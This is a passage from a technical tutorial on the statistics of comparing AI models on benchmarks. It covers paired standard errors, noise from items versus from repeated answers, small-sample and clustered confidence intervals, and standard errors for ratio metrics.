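A value of 1/9 would require a correlation of one third. Miller then calculates that detecting a three-point gap takes about 969 items when neither model has any prediction noise. The correct value of ω² gives about 727. As of February 2026, the paper's submission history listed only the original version from November 2024, so Miller had not corrected the figure there.

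The error also affects an example with 198 items and a prediction variance of 1/6 for each model. Miller calculates that averaging ten answers per item instead of one lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With ω² = 1/12, the gap falls from about 12.9 to 6.8 points.

The general formula is correct, and the error makes the advice to give new tests at least 1,000 items look less cautious than it is. The assumption of no prediction noise matters much more than this error. If both models in the first example had a prediction variance of 1/6 and gave one answer per item, detecting a three-point gap would take about 3,600 items.

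### How much does pairing help in practice?

Kotawala compared five open-weight models of similar size on four tests from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which gave 40 comparisons. An unpaired calculation required a median of 2.15 times as many items as a paired one, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39. These ratios closely match the theoretical value for two models of equal accuracy, 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their scores. Kotawala describes the unpaired calculation as Miller's formula, but Miller's formula subtracts the covariance and is already paired. The ratios are still a fair measure of how many more items an analyst needs when the covariance is left out.

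The number of items needed to detect a gap between two models can depend as much on the correlation between their scores as on the size of the gap. On MMLU-Pro, the second- and third-ranked models differed by 1.73 points, and their scores had a correlation of 0.93. Detecting that gap 80% of the time would take 778 items. The fifth- and sixth-ranked models differed by slightly more, 1.88 points, but their correlation was only 0.45, and detecting their gap equally often would take 5,786 items. Both item counts assume that items are independent.

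Of the 40 comparisons, 11 involved gaps too small for the test to detect reliably. These included every gap of up to two points and none above five. This standard is stricter than ordinary statistical significance because the observed gap must reach 2.80 standard errors instead of 1.96. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion with 10,042 items, two models differed by 0.46 points. McNemar's test found this difference just significant (p = 0.049), but reliably detecting a gap that small would take about 20,000 items. Falling short of Kotawala's standard does not mean two models are equally good or that a significant result is wrong.

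Kotawala also warns about a shortcut for calculating sample sizes, which is to take a formula based on one model's variance and multiply the result by 1 − ρ to account for pairing. This gives about half the required number of items, because the difference between the models' scores contains variance from both models. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, the shortcut gives 515 items instead of the required 1,028.

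### Wang's measurements of paired noise

An analyst who has only published accuracies cannot calculate a paired standard error, but may be able to guess it. In a study first released in December 2025 and later revised, Wang calculated the standard error of the difference for every pair of models on many tests, using millions of item-level results from public leaderboards and controlled experiments. The graphs leave out pairs whose scores are more than five standard errors apart, since nobody doubts those differences. For the remaining pairs, the paired standard error was usually close to the standard error of one model's own score:

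SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A) = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the model's accuracy. If two models have the same accuracy, this rule amounts to assuming that their scores have a correlation of 0.5. For A and B it gives a standard error of 0.0145 and a z-score of 2.76, which is much closer to the correct 3.18 than the unpaired 1.92.

Wang explains the pattern with a simple model in which both systems have the same chance of success on each item. That chance varies across items and follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which puts most items near 0 or 1. Half of each system's variance is then data noise and half is prediction noise. The data noise is identical for both systems, so it cancels in the difference between their scores. The prediction noise is independent, so its variances add, and the difference has variance p(1 − p), the same as one system's total variance. Even two runs of the same system would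 have a correlation of only 0.5.

The rule is less reliable for closely related models. The paired standard error for two equally accurate models is √(2(1 − ρ)) times one model's own. At a correlation of 0.99, the highest in Kotawala, the rule would overstate the paired standard error about sevenfold. Yang and Chen found that correlations within model families average 0.66 to 0.86, which suggests that the rule will also tend to be too cautious when a developer compares a new model with its predecessor. Wang notes that the rule understates the paired standard error when models score close to chance on a multiple-choice test, because their answers then behave more like independent guesses.

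Wang's other main finding is that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems for which Wang had about 1,000 answers per problem from each model, the prediction part of the standard error was typically at least twice the data part. Wang's results table from February 2026 shows how pairing changes the balance on two tests of fixing problems in real software. The figures are standard errors in percentage points, and each row covers 150 models:

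| Test | Items | One model's score | Data part | Paired difference | Data part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

Most of the uncertainty in a single model's score comes from the choice of items. That part nearly disappears in the difference between two models' scores, and almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the models' answers changing from run to run.

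### Averaging repeated answers

Because prediction noise dominates paired differences, collecting more answers per item can make a comparison much more precise. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for a model with an accuracy of 50%:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6% | 12% |
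| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, one answer | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2% | 2–4% |

Wang's figures are rounded, and the unrounded threshold in the top row is about 10.8 points. Pairing and averaging each remove about half of the variance. Pairing cancels most of the data noise, and averaging reduces the prediction noise. When both are used, the remaining variance comes mainly from real differences in which problems suit which model. A paired comparison can detect a lead of about 13 problems out of 164 with one answer per problem, or about three to seven with averaging.

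A second example comes from model training, where developers often compare two versions of a model by plotting their test scores as training proceeds. Wang took two training runs that started from the same model and scored both on the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified. Run B scored higher than run A throughout, but in an unpaired bootstrap, A came out ahead in many of the resampled sets. A paired bootstrap gave a z-score of 1.7, just short of the usual threshold. When Wang averaged each item's results over five consecutive stages of training, the z-score rose to 3.5.

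An increase of that size is plausible. Wang reports that the data part of the standard error for these runs was about one sixth of the prediction part, so averaging five independent answers would raise a z-score of 1.7 to about 3.6. The averaged result is evidence that run B was better over that stretch of training, not that any one version of the model was better.

Training curves, like reruns of a test, do not reveal data noise, so two curves that stay apart do not by themselves show that one model is better. Wang imagines a test whose items have leaked at random into the training data of two models, which can answer only the leaked items. If a few more items happen to have leaked into model B's data than into model A's, B's curve will stay above A's for the rest of training, although B would do no better on new items. The curves are informative only when data noise is small compared with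 prediction noise, as it was in the SWE-bench runs.

The right number of answers per item also depends on whether the analyst wants one model's score or a comparison. Abbas and colleagues run a model ten times on 100 random items to find how many answers per item would make the remaining prediction variance much smaller than the data variance. This rule is sensible for a single score. Wang's figures for SWE-bench Verified imply that going from 5 to 20 answers per item would reduce the standard error of one model's score only from about 1.9 to 1.8 points, but would reduce the standard error of a paired difference from about 0.9 to 0.5 points. An analyst comparing models should therefore apply the rule to the paired differences.

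### Limits of the paired comparison

Averaging over several answers per item changes what the comparison measures. Wang gives the example of 100 true/false items on which A has a 60% chance of being right each time and B has a 61% chance. With one answer per item, the standard error of the difference is about seven points, so the models are indistinguishable. If scores are averaged over enough answers per item, B is certain to come out ahead. But if each model answers many times and submits its most common answer, both will score 100%. All three results are correct, and which one is useful depends on how people will use the models.

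The model with the higher average can be the less useful one. Suppose A has a 10% chance of solving any item on each attempt, while B always solves half of the items and never solves the others. A's average is 10% and B's is 50%. If a program can check the answers and each model can try as often as necessary, A will eventually solve every item, while B will remain at 50%.

Wang's measurements all come from tests scored right or wrong, so the rule for guessing a paired standard error may not hold for other kinds of scores. Wang also treats items as independent, but notes that SWE-bench contains groups of related items and that correcting for this would widen the intervals.

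A paired test cannot detect faulty items, either. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. In Wang's data, all 150 models failed the same 39% of that test's items. An item that every model fails does not change McNemar's z-score, but it makes the measured lead smaller. Faulty items that some models pass are more harmful, because they create disagreements unrelated to ability. If one model's style of answer suits the faults, its lead can be highly significant on a paired test even if it is no more skilled.

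## When is the standard error too unstable to divide by?

A standard error is too unstable to divide by when too few independent observations determine its value. With 1,000 independent items, it is usually close to a constant, so Slutsky's theorem applies. It can be far from that constant when a test has few items, a model gets nearly all items right or nearly all wrong, two models disagree on only a few items, or the items come from only a few sources. The usual confidence intervals then tend to be too narrow.

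### Perfect scores

When each item is scored 0 or 1, the standard error is √(Ā(1 − Ā)/n), which is zero when a model gets every item right. The usual 95% interval, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), then runs from 100% to 100%, however many items the test has. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports such intervals for real models on a 20-item test of tool use and on 15 problems from a math competition. It also reports intervals that extend above 100%, which happens on a 20-item test when a model gets 17, 18 or 19 items right.

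Suppose a model's true accuracy is 95%. On a 20-item test, it gets a perfect score about 36% of the time, and the zero-width interval then misses the true accuracy. The nominal 95% interval's *coverage*, the probability that it contains the true accuracy, is only about 64%. The dependence between a score and its standard error hardly mattered in the earlier pass-mark example with 1,000 items, but with 20 items it can make the denominator zero.

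The *Wilson interval*, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids the estimated standard error. For each candidate value θ of the true accuracy, the analyst calculates the standard error that θ would imply, and keeps θ if

|Ā − θ| ≤ z√(θ(1 − θ)/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The right-hand side is not random, because θ is a fixed candidate and not an estimate. Squaring both sides and solving for θ gives the endpoints

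(Ā + z²/2n ± z√(Ā(1 − Ā)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For a perfect score on 20 items, the interval is 83.9% to 100%. Anglin (2026) explains in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* that its midpoint is the score the model would have if it answered about four more imaginary items, half right and half wrong. The simpler *Agresti–Coull interval* adds two right and two wrong answers and then applies the usual formula.

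When the true accuracy is 95% and the test has 20 items, the Wilson interval's coverage is about 92%. Coverage cannot be exactly 95% at every accuracy, because the score can take only 21 values. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* guarantees at least 95% coverage but is wider. For the perfect score, its lower limit is 83.2%.

A *Bayesian interval* starts from a prior distribution, which describes what the analyst considers plausible before seeing results. If every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally plausible and the model gets k of n items right, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k). The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 20 right answers out of 20, it is 83.9% to 99.9%.

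Anglin simulated tests of 10 to 250 items with true accuracies of 50% to 95%. When accuracy was high and the test had fewer than 50 items, the usual interval's coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less. The Wilson, Agresti–Coull and Clopper–Pearson intervals all had coverage near or above 95%. The ordinary bootstrap also performed poorly, since resampling a list of only right answers can produce only right answers. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer before resampling largely solved the problem.

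### How many items are enough?

Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 tests of a single model. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each one, generated 200 tests at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. Even with 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy in only 92.5% of tests. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had coverage close to 95% at every size. In a separate simulation of paired comparisons, every non-Bayesian method was well below its target coverage on small tests.

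The Bayesian method did well in the main simulations partly because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that the method used as its prior, which guarantees 95% coverage on average. Their additional simulations with mismatched priors are a better test. In those, Bayesian coverage was generally no lower than the usual interval's, and often better. The Wilson interval uses no prior, so its good results are more persuasive.

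Miller views the central limit theorem more favorably and recommends it for any test with many questions and scores of finite variance. Miller and Bowyer and colleagues disagree less than the title of the 2025 paper suggests, because Bowyer and colleagues agree that the usual interval works on tests with thousands of items, and Miller doesn't say how many questions are enough. For model A, which got 700 of 1,000 items right, the usual interval is 0.672 to 0.728 and the Wilson interval is 0.671 to 0.728. The Wilson interval is the better default for a single model's accuracy because it takes no extra effort and is much better on small tests.

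The precision of the standard error depends on how often the rarer outcome occurs, so the standard error can be unstable even on a large test. Suppose a model fails 0.2% of the time on a test with 1,000 items. We would expect two failures, but there is about a 13.5% chance of none, in which case the standard error is zero. The usual 95% interval would contain the true failure rate only about 86% of the time. This problem can arise when models have nearly mastered a test, or when the test is designed to detect rare failures.

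### When two models rarely disagree

In a paired comparison, the items the models disagree on determine the precision of the standard error. Suppose models A and B each answer 500 items, A alone is right on five, B alone is right on none, and they agree on the other 495. McNemar's z-score is 5/√5 = 2.24 (p = 0.025), which looks significant.

The exact version of McNemar's test uses coin-toss probabilities instead of a standard error. The probability of five heads in five fair tosses is 1/32. Five tails would be equally extreme, so

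p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625,

which is not significant at the 5% level. In general, if there are m disagreements and the more successful model wins k of them, the p-value is twice the probability of k or more heads in m tosses, up to a maximum of 1. This calculation is valid for any m and requires no convergence. It does still require independent items.

With five disagreements or fewer, no result can be significant at the 5% level. With six, only a 6–0 result can be (p = 0.031). With eight, an 8–0 result is significant (p = 0.008) but a 7–1 result is not (p = 0.070), so the actual false positive rate is 0.8%. Some analysts make the test less conservative by using a *mid-p* value, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. But the mid-p value for a 5–0 result is 0.031, and calling that result significant gives a false positive rate of 6.25% when there are exactly five disagreements.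 With many disagreements, the choice of method hardly matters. For the earlier 100–60 result, the exact p-value is about 0.0020 and the normal approximation gives 0.0016.

If the models agree on every item, the paired standard error is zero and the z-score is 0/0. The analyst can still bound the true difference in accuracy, because it cannot exceed the true rate of disagreement. If that rate were 1.5% or more, the chance of seeing no disagreements in 200 items would be below 5%. Complete agreement on 200 items is therefore good evidence that the models' accuracies differ by less than 1.5 percentage points.

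### Clustered items

Many tests contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage. These *clusters* may be independent of each other, but the scores within a cluster are not. Miller recommends a *clustered standard error*, which allows for any pattern of dependence within clusters. The analyst subtracts the overall average from every score, adds up the results within each cluster, and calculates

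SE = √(R₁² + R₂² + … + R_G²) / n,

where R_g is the sum for cluster g, G is the number of clusters and n is the number of items. If a model does unusually well on a whole passage, the deviations add up before the analyst squares them, which makes the standard error larger. To compare two models, the analyst applies the same formula to the paired differences.

Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests:

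| Test | Items | Clusters | Clustered standard error | Naive standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 1.34 | 0.44 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (math in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.62 | 0.86 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 1.10 |

A ratio of 3.05 means that DROP's 9,622 questions are about as informative as 1,034 independent ones. For equal clusters of m items, clustering multiplies the variance by approximately 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the *design effect*, where ρ is the correlation between scores in the same cluster. MGSM has 250 problems, each in ten languages, so its ratio of 1.88 implies a ρ of about 0.28.

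All three tests have hundreds of clusters, enough for the law of large numbers to apply to the cluster sums. Suitably scaled, the clustered standard error therefore converges to the right constant, while the naive standard error converges to one that is too small.

### Why more items cannot replace more clusters

Suppose a test has G clusters of m items each, and C_g is the model's average score on cluster g. The clustered standard error simplifies to

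SE = √((C₁ − C̄)² + … + (C_G − C̄)²) / G,

which contains no m. As m grows, each C_g approaches the model's true accuracy on that cluster. These accuracies still differ from one cluster to another, so the standard error approaches a value that depends on which clusters happened to enter the test. That limit is random, and Slutsky's theorem does not apply.

Suppose there are five clusters, and the true accuracies of all possible clusters follow a normal distribution. However many items each cluster holds, the estimated standard error will fall anywhere between 35% and 167% of its correct value in 95% of repetitions. (This calculation divides by √(G(G − 1)) instead of G, the usual correction for small samples.)

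The analyst can still find the distribution of the ratio, because the joint limiting distribution of the numerator and denominator is known. The ratio follows Student's t-distribution with G − 1 *degrees of freedom*, which determine how heavy the tails are. For five clusters, the correct cutoff at the 5% level is 2.78. An analyst who uses 1.96 instead will get false positives about 12% of the time. Miller's formula divides by G rather than G − 1, which makes the standard error slightly smaller and raises the rate to about 15%.

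| Clusters | Correct cutoff | False positives at 1.96 | False positives at 1.96, Miller's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.78 | 12.2% | 15.4% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 8.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 2.09 | 6.5% | 7.1% |
| 50 | 2.01 | 5.6% | 5.8% |

The correct cutoffs in the table apply to the standard error with the small-sample correction.

Economists have studied this problem because their data often come from a few states or countries. Bester, Conley and Hansen (2011), in *Inference with dependent data using cluster covariance estimators*, held the number of clusters fixed while each cluster grew, and obtained a t-distribution that uses the number of clusters as the sample size. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, object that the proof needs very strong assumptions. The clusters must be equal in size, and dependence within each one must be weak enough for a central limit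 theorem to hold. The second assumption rules out even the simplest model of clustering, in which one random shift affects every item in a cluster.

The objection matters for AI tests because a difficult passage or code repository may lower a model's score on every item based on it. The t-distribution then relies on accuracies being normally distributed across clusters, which an analyst with five clusters can hardly check. The t-distribution is still a much better approximation than the normal distribution.

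The clusters need not be equally variable. In *t-Statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference*, Ibragimov and Mueller propose estimating each cluster separately and applying an ordinary t-test to the estimates. They rely on a theorem that the t-test remains conservative at significance levels of 5% or lower when the observations are independent and normal but have different variances.

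For example, suppose model A's lead over B in five repositories is 9, −1, 6, 2 and 4 points. The average lead is 4 points, with a standard error of 1.70, so t = 2.35. This exceeds the normal cutoff of 1.96 but not the cutoff of 2.78 for a t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, so the lead is not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.08). The test gives every repository equal weight, so it assesses the average lead per repository, which can differ from the average lead per item.

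Very unequal clusters are more dangerous when the analyst weights items equally. MacKinnon and colleagues report that the t-distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in some cases and unreliable with 200 in others. In one extreme simulation, where a single cluster contained half of the observations, the false positive rate of a nominal 5% test rose with the number of clusters and approached 50% at 201 clusters. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026) develops a partial remedy, which is to estimate the degrees of freedom from the mean and variance of the estimated variance instead of setting them to G − 1.

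### SWE-bench Verified and its 12 repositories

The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 code repositories, and nearly half come from one of them, the web framework Django. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) used 129 public submissions to study how much scores vary when an evaluator saves money by running only 40 tasks. The standard deviation of a score was typically 7.1 points with 40 tasks chosen at random, and 9.0 points with 20 tasks from each of two repositories. Forty tasks from two repositories therefore gave a score only about as precise as 26 random tasks would.

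Qiu also tested the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole repositories from those the evaluator ran. Its 95% intervals had coverage of 91% with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one. With only one repository, every resample is identical, so the interval has zero width.

The effect was larger on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school math problems in which each template generates many variants. Qiu kept the number of problems at 100 and varied the number of templates:

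| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage, naive interval | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The naive interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, although the true spread more than tripled. Templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance in the model's success rates, so a second variant of the same template added little information.

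Qiu estimates ρ from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same test, and multiplies the width of the naive interval by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For ten variants per template and a ρ of 0.74, the multiplier is about 2.8. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the GSM-Symbolic sets with repeated templates, and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench Verified, even with a single repository. Three earlier submissions were almost as useful as ten for predicting the spread of a typical new submission's scores. The method worked less well for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, with coverage as low as 76%.

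A small ρ can matter when clusters are large. On SWE-bench Verified, differences between repositories typically accounted for only 3.4% of the variance in results. If the 500 tasks were split equally among 12 repositories, that share would make the standard error for generalizing to new repositories about 1.5 times the naive one. Qiu's figures are for single scores. In a comparison, a repository's effect largely cancels out if it is equally difficult for both models, so the analyst should estimate ρ from the paired differences.

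Clusters and near-perfect scores can also occur together. Anglin handles both by replacing n in the Wilson formula with an effective number of items,

n* = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) × (1.96/t)²,

where t is the cutoff for G − 1 degrees of freedom. With 20 authors, 30 texts from each and a ρ of 0.1, the 600 texts count as about 135. In Anglin's simulation of roughly this case, with a true accuracy of 90%, the Agresti–Coull interval had a coverage of 93.0% when the adjustment covered only the design effect, and 94.7% when it also included the t cutoff.

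### One lead, several standard errors

Before choosing a standard error, an analyst has to decide what counts as an independent unit. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) shows how much this decision matters in an analysis of 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. With 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt, each model has 570,000 scores. The choice of unit changes the standard error and the degrees of freedom, but not the difference between two models' averages.

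When Neuhof and Benjamini treated every combination of question and prompt as a unit, they could separate all the models clearly. Treating the 100 prompts as units gave a similar result. But when they averaged within each subject and treated the 57 subjects as units, the models overlapped, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. This happened because the models' relative strengths varied more between subjects than between prompts. The smaller number of units did not explain the overlap, since a random selection of 57 prompts still separated the models.

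An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose A leads B by two points, and the differences vary as follows:

| Unit | Number of units | Standard deviation of differences (points) | Standard error (points) | Lead divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and prompt | 570,000 | 40 | 0.05 | 38 |
| Prompt | 100 | 1 | 0.10 | 20 |
| Question, with subjects fixed | 5,700 | 35 | 0.46 | 4.3 |
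| Subject | 57 | 6 | 0.79 | 2.5 |

With this many units, all four standard errors are fairly stable, so the difficulty is choosing which one to divide by. The prompt row is for someone who will ask the same questions in new words. The subject row is for someone who wants to know which model would do better on subjects outside the test, and assumes the 57 subjects resemble a random sample of subjects. The third row's method, which Neuhof and Benjamini do not use at benchmark level, suits an analyst who cares about exactly these 57 subjects but wants to generalize to new questions in them. The analyst averages over prompts for each question, then measures how much the differences vary within each subject.

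Neuhof and Benjamini say that the top row's method supports conclusions only about the existing test. Even for that purpose, its standard error is too large because it includes variation between questions, which would not change if someone repeated the test. For conclusions about new questions or subjects, the standard error is far too small because the method counts each question 100 times.

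## What changes when one score is divided by another?

Dividing one model's score by another's gives a valid comparison if the standard error accounts for the errors in both scores and their covariance. Model A's accuracy of 0.70 is 1.061 times model B's 0.66. The 95% interval for that ratio is 1.02 to 1.10 when the standard error includes the covariance, but without it the interval includes 1, the value for two equally accurate models. Unlike a difference, a ratio becomes unreliable when the denominator is close to zero relative to its standard error.

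### Ratio metrics in AI evaluation

The simplest ratio metric is *relative improvement*, Ā/B̄ − 1, which is 6.1% for A and B. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) use it in *CharacterFlywheel* to report how much each new model increased people's use of Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *FactCorrector* (2026), which describes a system for correcting factual errors in generated text, instead divides the difference between the two scores by their average, which gives 5.9% for A and B. This formula still works when one score is zero, but the result is then always 200% or −200%, whether the other score is 0.01 or 0.9.

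*Relative error reduction* compares error rates instead of accuracies. B is wrong on 34% of items and A on 30%, so A makes 11.8% fewer errors. The same four-point lead is therefore a 6% improvement or a 12% improvement, depending on the denominator. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, use relative error reduction under the name *closed fraction*:

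(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's measured score and the optimum is 1.

A related metric replaces the perfect score with another model's score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, study how well a strong model can learn from a weaker model's labels. Their *performance gap recovered* is

(S − W) / (G − W),

where W is the weak model's score, G is the strong model's score after training on correct labels, and S is its score after training with only the weak model's supervision. In a task of predicting which chat response people prefer, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. A team of AI agents recovered 0.97 within five days.

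Other ratio metrics allow for models that decline to answer. *Attempted accuracy* is the share of attempted answers that are right. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports it alongside ordinary accuracy because guessing raises ordinary accuracy, while declining difficult questions raises attempted accuracy. On its test of factual recall, o3 had the higher accuracy, at 57.0%, but GPT-5 had the higher attempted accuracy, at 64.3%. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) says that readers must consider attempted accuracy together with *coverage*, the share of questions that the model attempts.

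*Hallucination rate* has at least two definitions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not get right, which also includes partly right answers and refusals. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of medical assistants' memory, also uses the unsuccessful answers as its denominator. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* divides by all questions. The choice can reverse a comparison, as two invented models with 1,000 questions each show:

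| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 400 |
| Wrong | 200 | 200 |
| Declined | 200 | 400 |
| Attempted accuracy | 75% | 67% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 50% | 33% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 20% | 20% |

P and Q give the same number of wrong answers. P has the higher hallucination rate under the first definition only because it answers more questions correctly, which leaves fewer in the denominator. In the 2025 results of Jackson and colleagues, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each answered 39% of questions correctly, but Grok 4 had a hallucination rate of 64% and GPT-5 had one of 81%. Grok 4 therefore answered about 39% of all questions incorrectly, and GPT-5 about 49%.

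### The standard error of a ratio

The *delta method* approximates a curved function by a straight line near the true values, which makes its variance easy to calculate. Let μ_A and μ_B be the true accuracies and ρ = μ_A/μ_B the true ratio. (Earlier sections used ρ for a correlation.) The ratio rises by 1/μ_B for each unit of error in Ā and falls by ρ/μ_B for each unit of error in B̄, so

Ā/B̄ − ρ ≈ [(Ā − μ_A) − ρ(B̄ − μ_B)] / μ_B.

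The expression in square brackets is the average over items of Aᵢ − ρBᵢ, because μ_A = ρμ_B. An analyst can therefore treat the ratio much like a paired difference, with one number per item. Its variance is

[Var(A) − 2ρCov(A, B) + ρ²Var(B)] / (nμ_B²).

For A and B, the bracket is 0.21 − 0.2927 + 0.2524 = 0.1697. Dividing by 1,000 × 0.66² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.020 and an interval of 1.022 to 1.099. Leaving out the covariance nearly triples the bracket to 0.4624, which gives a standard error of 0.033 and an interval of 0.997 to 1.124.

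The same standard error can be calculated directly from the item scores, without calculating the covariance separately. Each item contributes Aᵢ − 1.061Bᵢ, which is 1 if only A is right, −1.061 if only B is right, −0.061 if both are right and 0 if neither is. These values have a standard deviation of 0.412, and dividing that by √1,000 and then by 0.66 gives 0.020 again. *KBF* (2026), which presents a method for checking which language model an online service is really running, uses this calculation with batches of requests instead of items.

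The delta method gives the relative error reduction of 11.8% a standard error of 3.5 percentage points and an interval of 4.9% to 18.6%. It also works for the *odds ratio*, which is A's odds of success, 0.70/0.30, divided by B's, 0.66/0.34. The estimated odds ratio is 1.20, and applying the delta method to its logarithm gives an interval of 1.07 to 1.35. The method removes a restriction described by Bowyer and colleagues, who write that the central limit theorem can provide an interval only for the difference between two accuracies, because the odds ratio is not a linear function of them. An advantage of the odds ratio over the other two ratios is that comparing the models' odds of failure instead gives exactly the reciprocal, so the choice between successes and errors does not change the strength of the result.

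### What Slutsky's theorem contributes

Slutsky's theorem alone does not give the standard error of a ratio. Both scores converge to constants, so the theorem implies that Ā/B̄ converges to ρ, but not how far the ratio typically is from ρ. To find that, the analyst has to look at the scaled error, which can be written exactly as

√n(Ā/B̄ − ρ) = [√n(Ā − μ_A) − ρ√n(B̄ − μ_B)] / B̄.

Both terms in the numerator stay random as n grows, so the analyst needs their joint limiting distribution, which the multivariate central limit theorem gives. Slutsky's theorem then lets the analyst replace B̄ in the denominator with the constant μ_B.

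*Which Effect of Race?* (2026), a paper on causal inference, follows the same two steps for a ratio of two estimated effects. It applies a central limit theorem to the numerator, then treats the denominator as fixed because it converges to a positive constant. In *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations*, Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2019) start from the multivariate central limit theorem and the delta method, then use Slutsky's theorem to replace the unknown variance with an estimate.

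Dividing A's standard error by 0.66 is a mistake because it treats B̄ as fixed. The result here, 0.022, happens to be close to the correct 0.020. For two equally accurate models, this shortcut is right only if their scores have a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, the result is more than twice the correct standard error, and at zero it is about 29% too small.

### The Fieller interval

The delta method can give slightly inconsistent answers about whether A and B are equally accurate. The estimated improvement in accuracy is 3.07 standard errors from zero, the reduction in errors is 3.37 and the paired difference is 3.18. The *Fieller interval*, named after the statistician Edgar Fieller, avoids this. For each candidate ratio r, the analyst tests whether the average of Aᵢ − rBᵢ could be zero, and keeps r if

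(Ā − rB̄)² ≤ 1.96² × [Var(A) − 2rCov(A, B) + r²Var(B)] / n.

Fieller's method tests every candidate ratio r, just as the Wilson interval tests every candidate value of a single accuracy. It never divides by B̄, so it doesn't need a straight-line approximation. For A and B, solving the quadratic inequality gives an interval of 1.023 to 1.100. At r = 1, the inequality is the paired test of the difference, so the Fieller interval excludes 1 if and only if the paired difference is significant. The same is true of the Fieller interval for the ratio of error rates.

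The Fieller formula in *CharacterFlywheel* correctly omits a covariance term, because different people used each model and the two averages are therefore independent. Nie and colleagues randomly assigned users to either the new model or the current one, typically 10% of traffic to each, and compared the groups over a week. For the version released in February 2025, they estimated that the breadth of engagement rose by 8.8%, with an interval of 6.5% to 11.2%. If we applied their formula to A and B, which answered the same items, the interval for the ratio of their scores would be 0.999 to 1.127, and A's lead would no longer be significant.

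Randomization does not solve every problem with a ratio. The report's measure of engagement *depth* divides total engagement by the number of users who engaged at all. If a new model attracts many casual users, depth can fall even though nobody uses the product less. Attempted accuracy has the same problem because the model under test helps determine which cases enter the denominator.

Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, compared the two kinds of interval for use in Microsoft's online experiments. They simulated 10,000 datasets for each setting and recorded how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true relative change:

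| Data | Observations per group | Fieller | Delta method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong (true rates 0.5 and 0.6) | 20 | 95.4% | 94.0% |
| Right or wrong | 50 | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| Right or wrong | 2,000 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Counts (true means 1 and 1.1) | 20 | 94.0% | 93.2% |
| Counts | 2,000 | 94.9% | 94.9% |

They recommend the delta method because it is simpler and nearly as accurate. This is reasonable for large tests with ordinary accuracies in the denominator. But the two groups in the simulations were independent, so the results do not show the effect of leaving out a covariance. The true denominator was also at least four standard errors above zero in every setting, even with 20 observations.

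Two formulas in that paper need correcting before use. In the Fieller formula, g is 1.96 standard errors of the denominator divided by the denominator, all squared. The printed version multiplies by n where it should divide, which for A and B would make g about 1,979 instead of 0.002. The paper also adds a bias correction that it should subtract. When the two scores are independent, Ā/B̄ is on average slightly above the true ratio, because a denominator that is too low raises the ratio more than one that is too high by the same amount lowers it. For A and B, the bias is about 0.0002, or 1% of the standard error.

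### When a model's own answers determine the denominator

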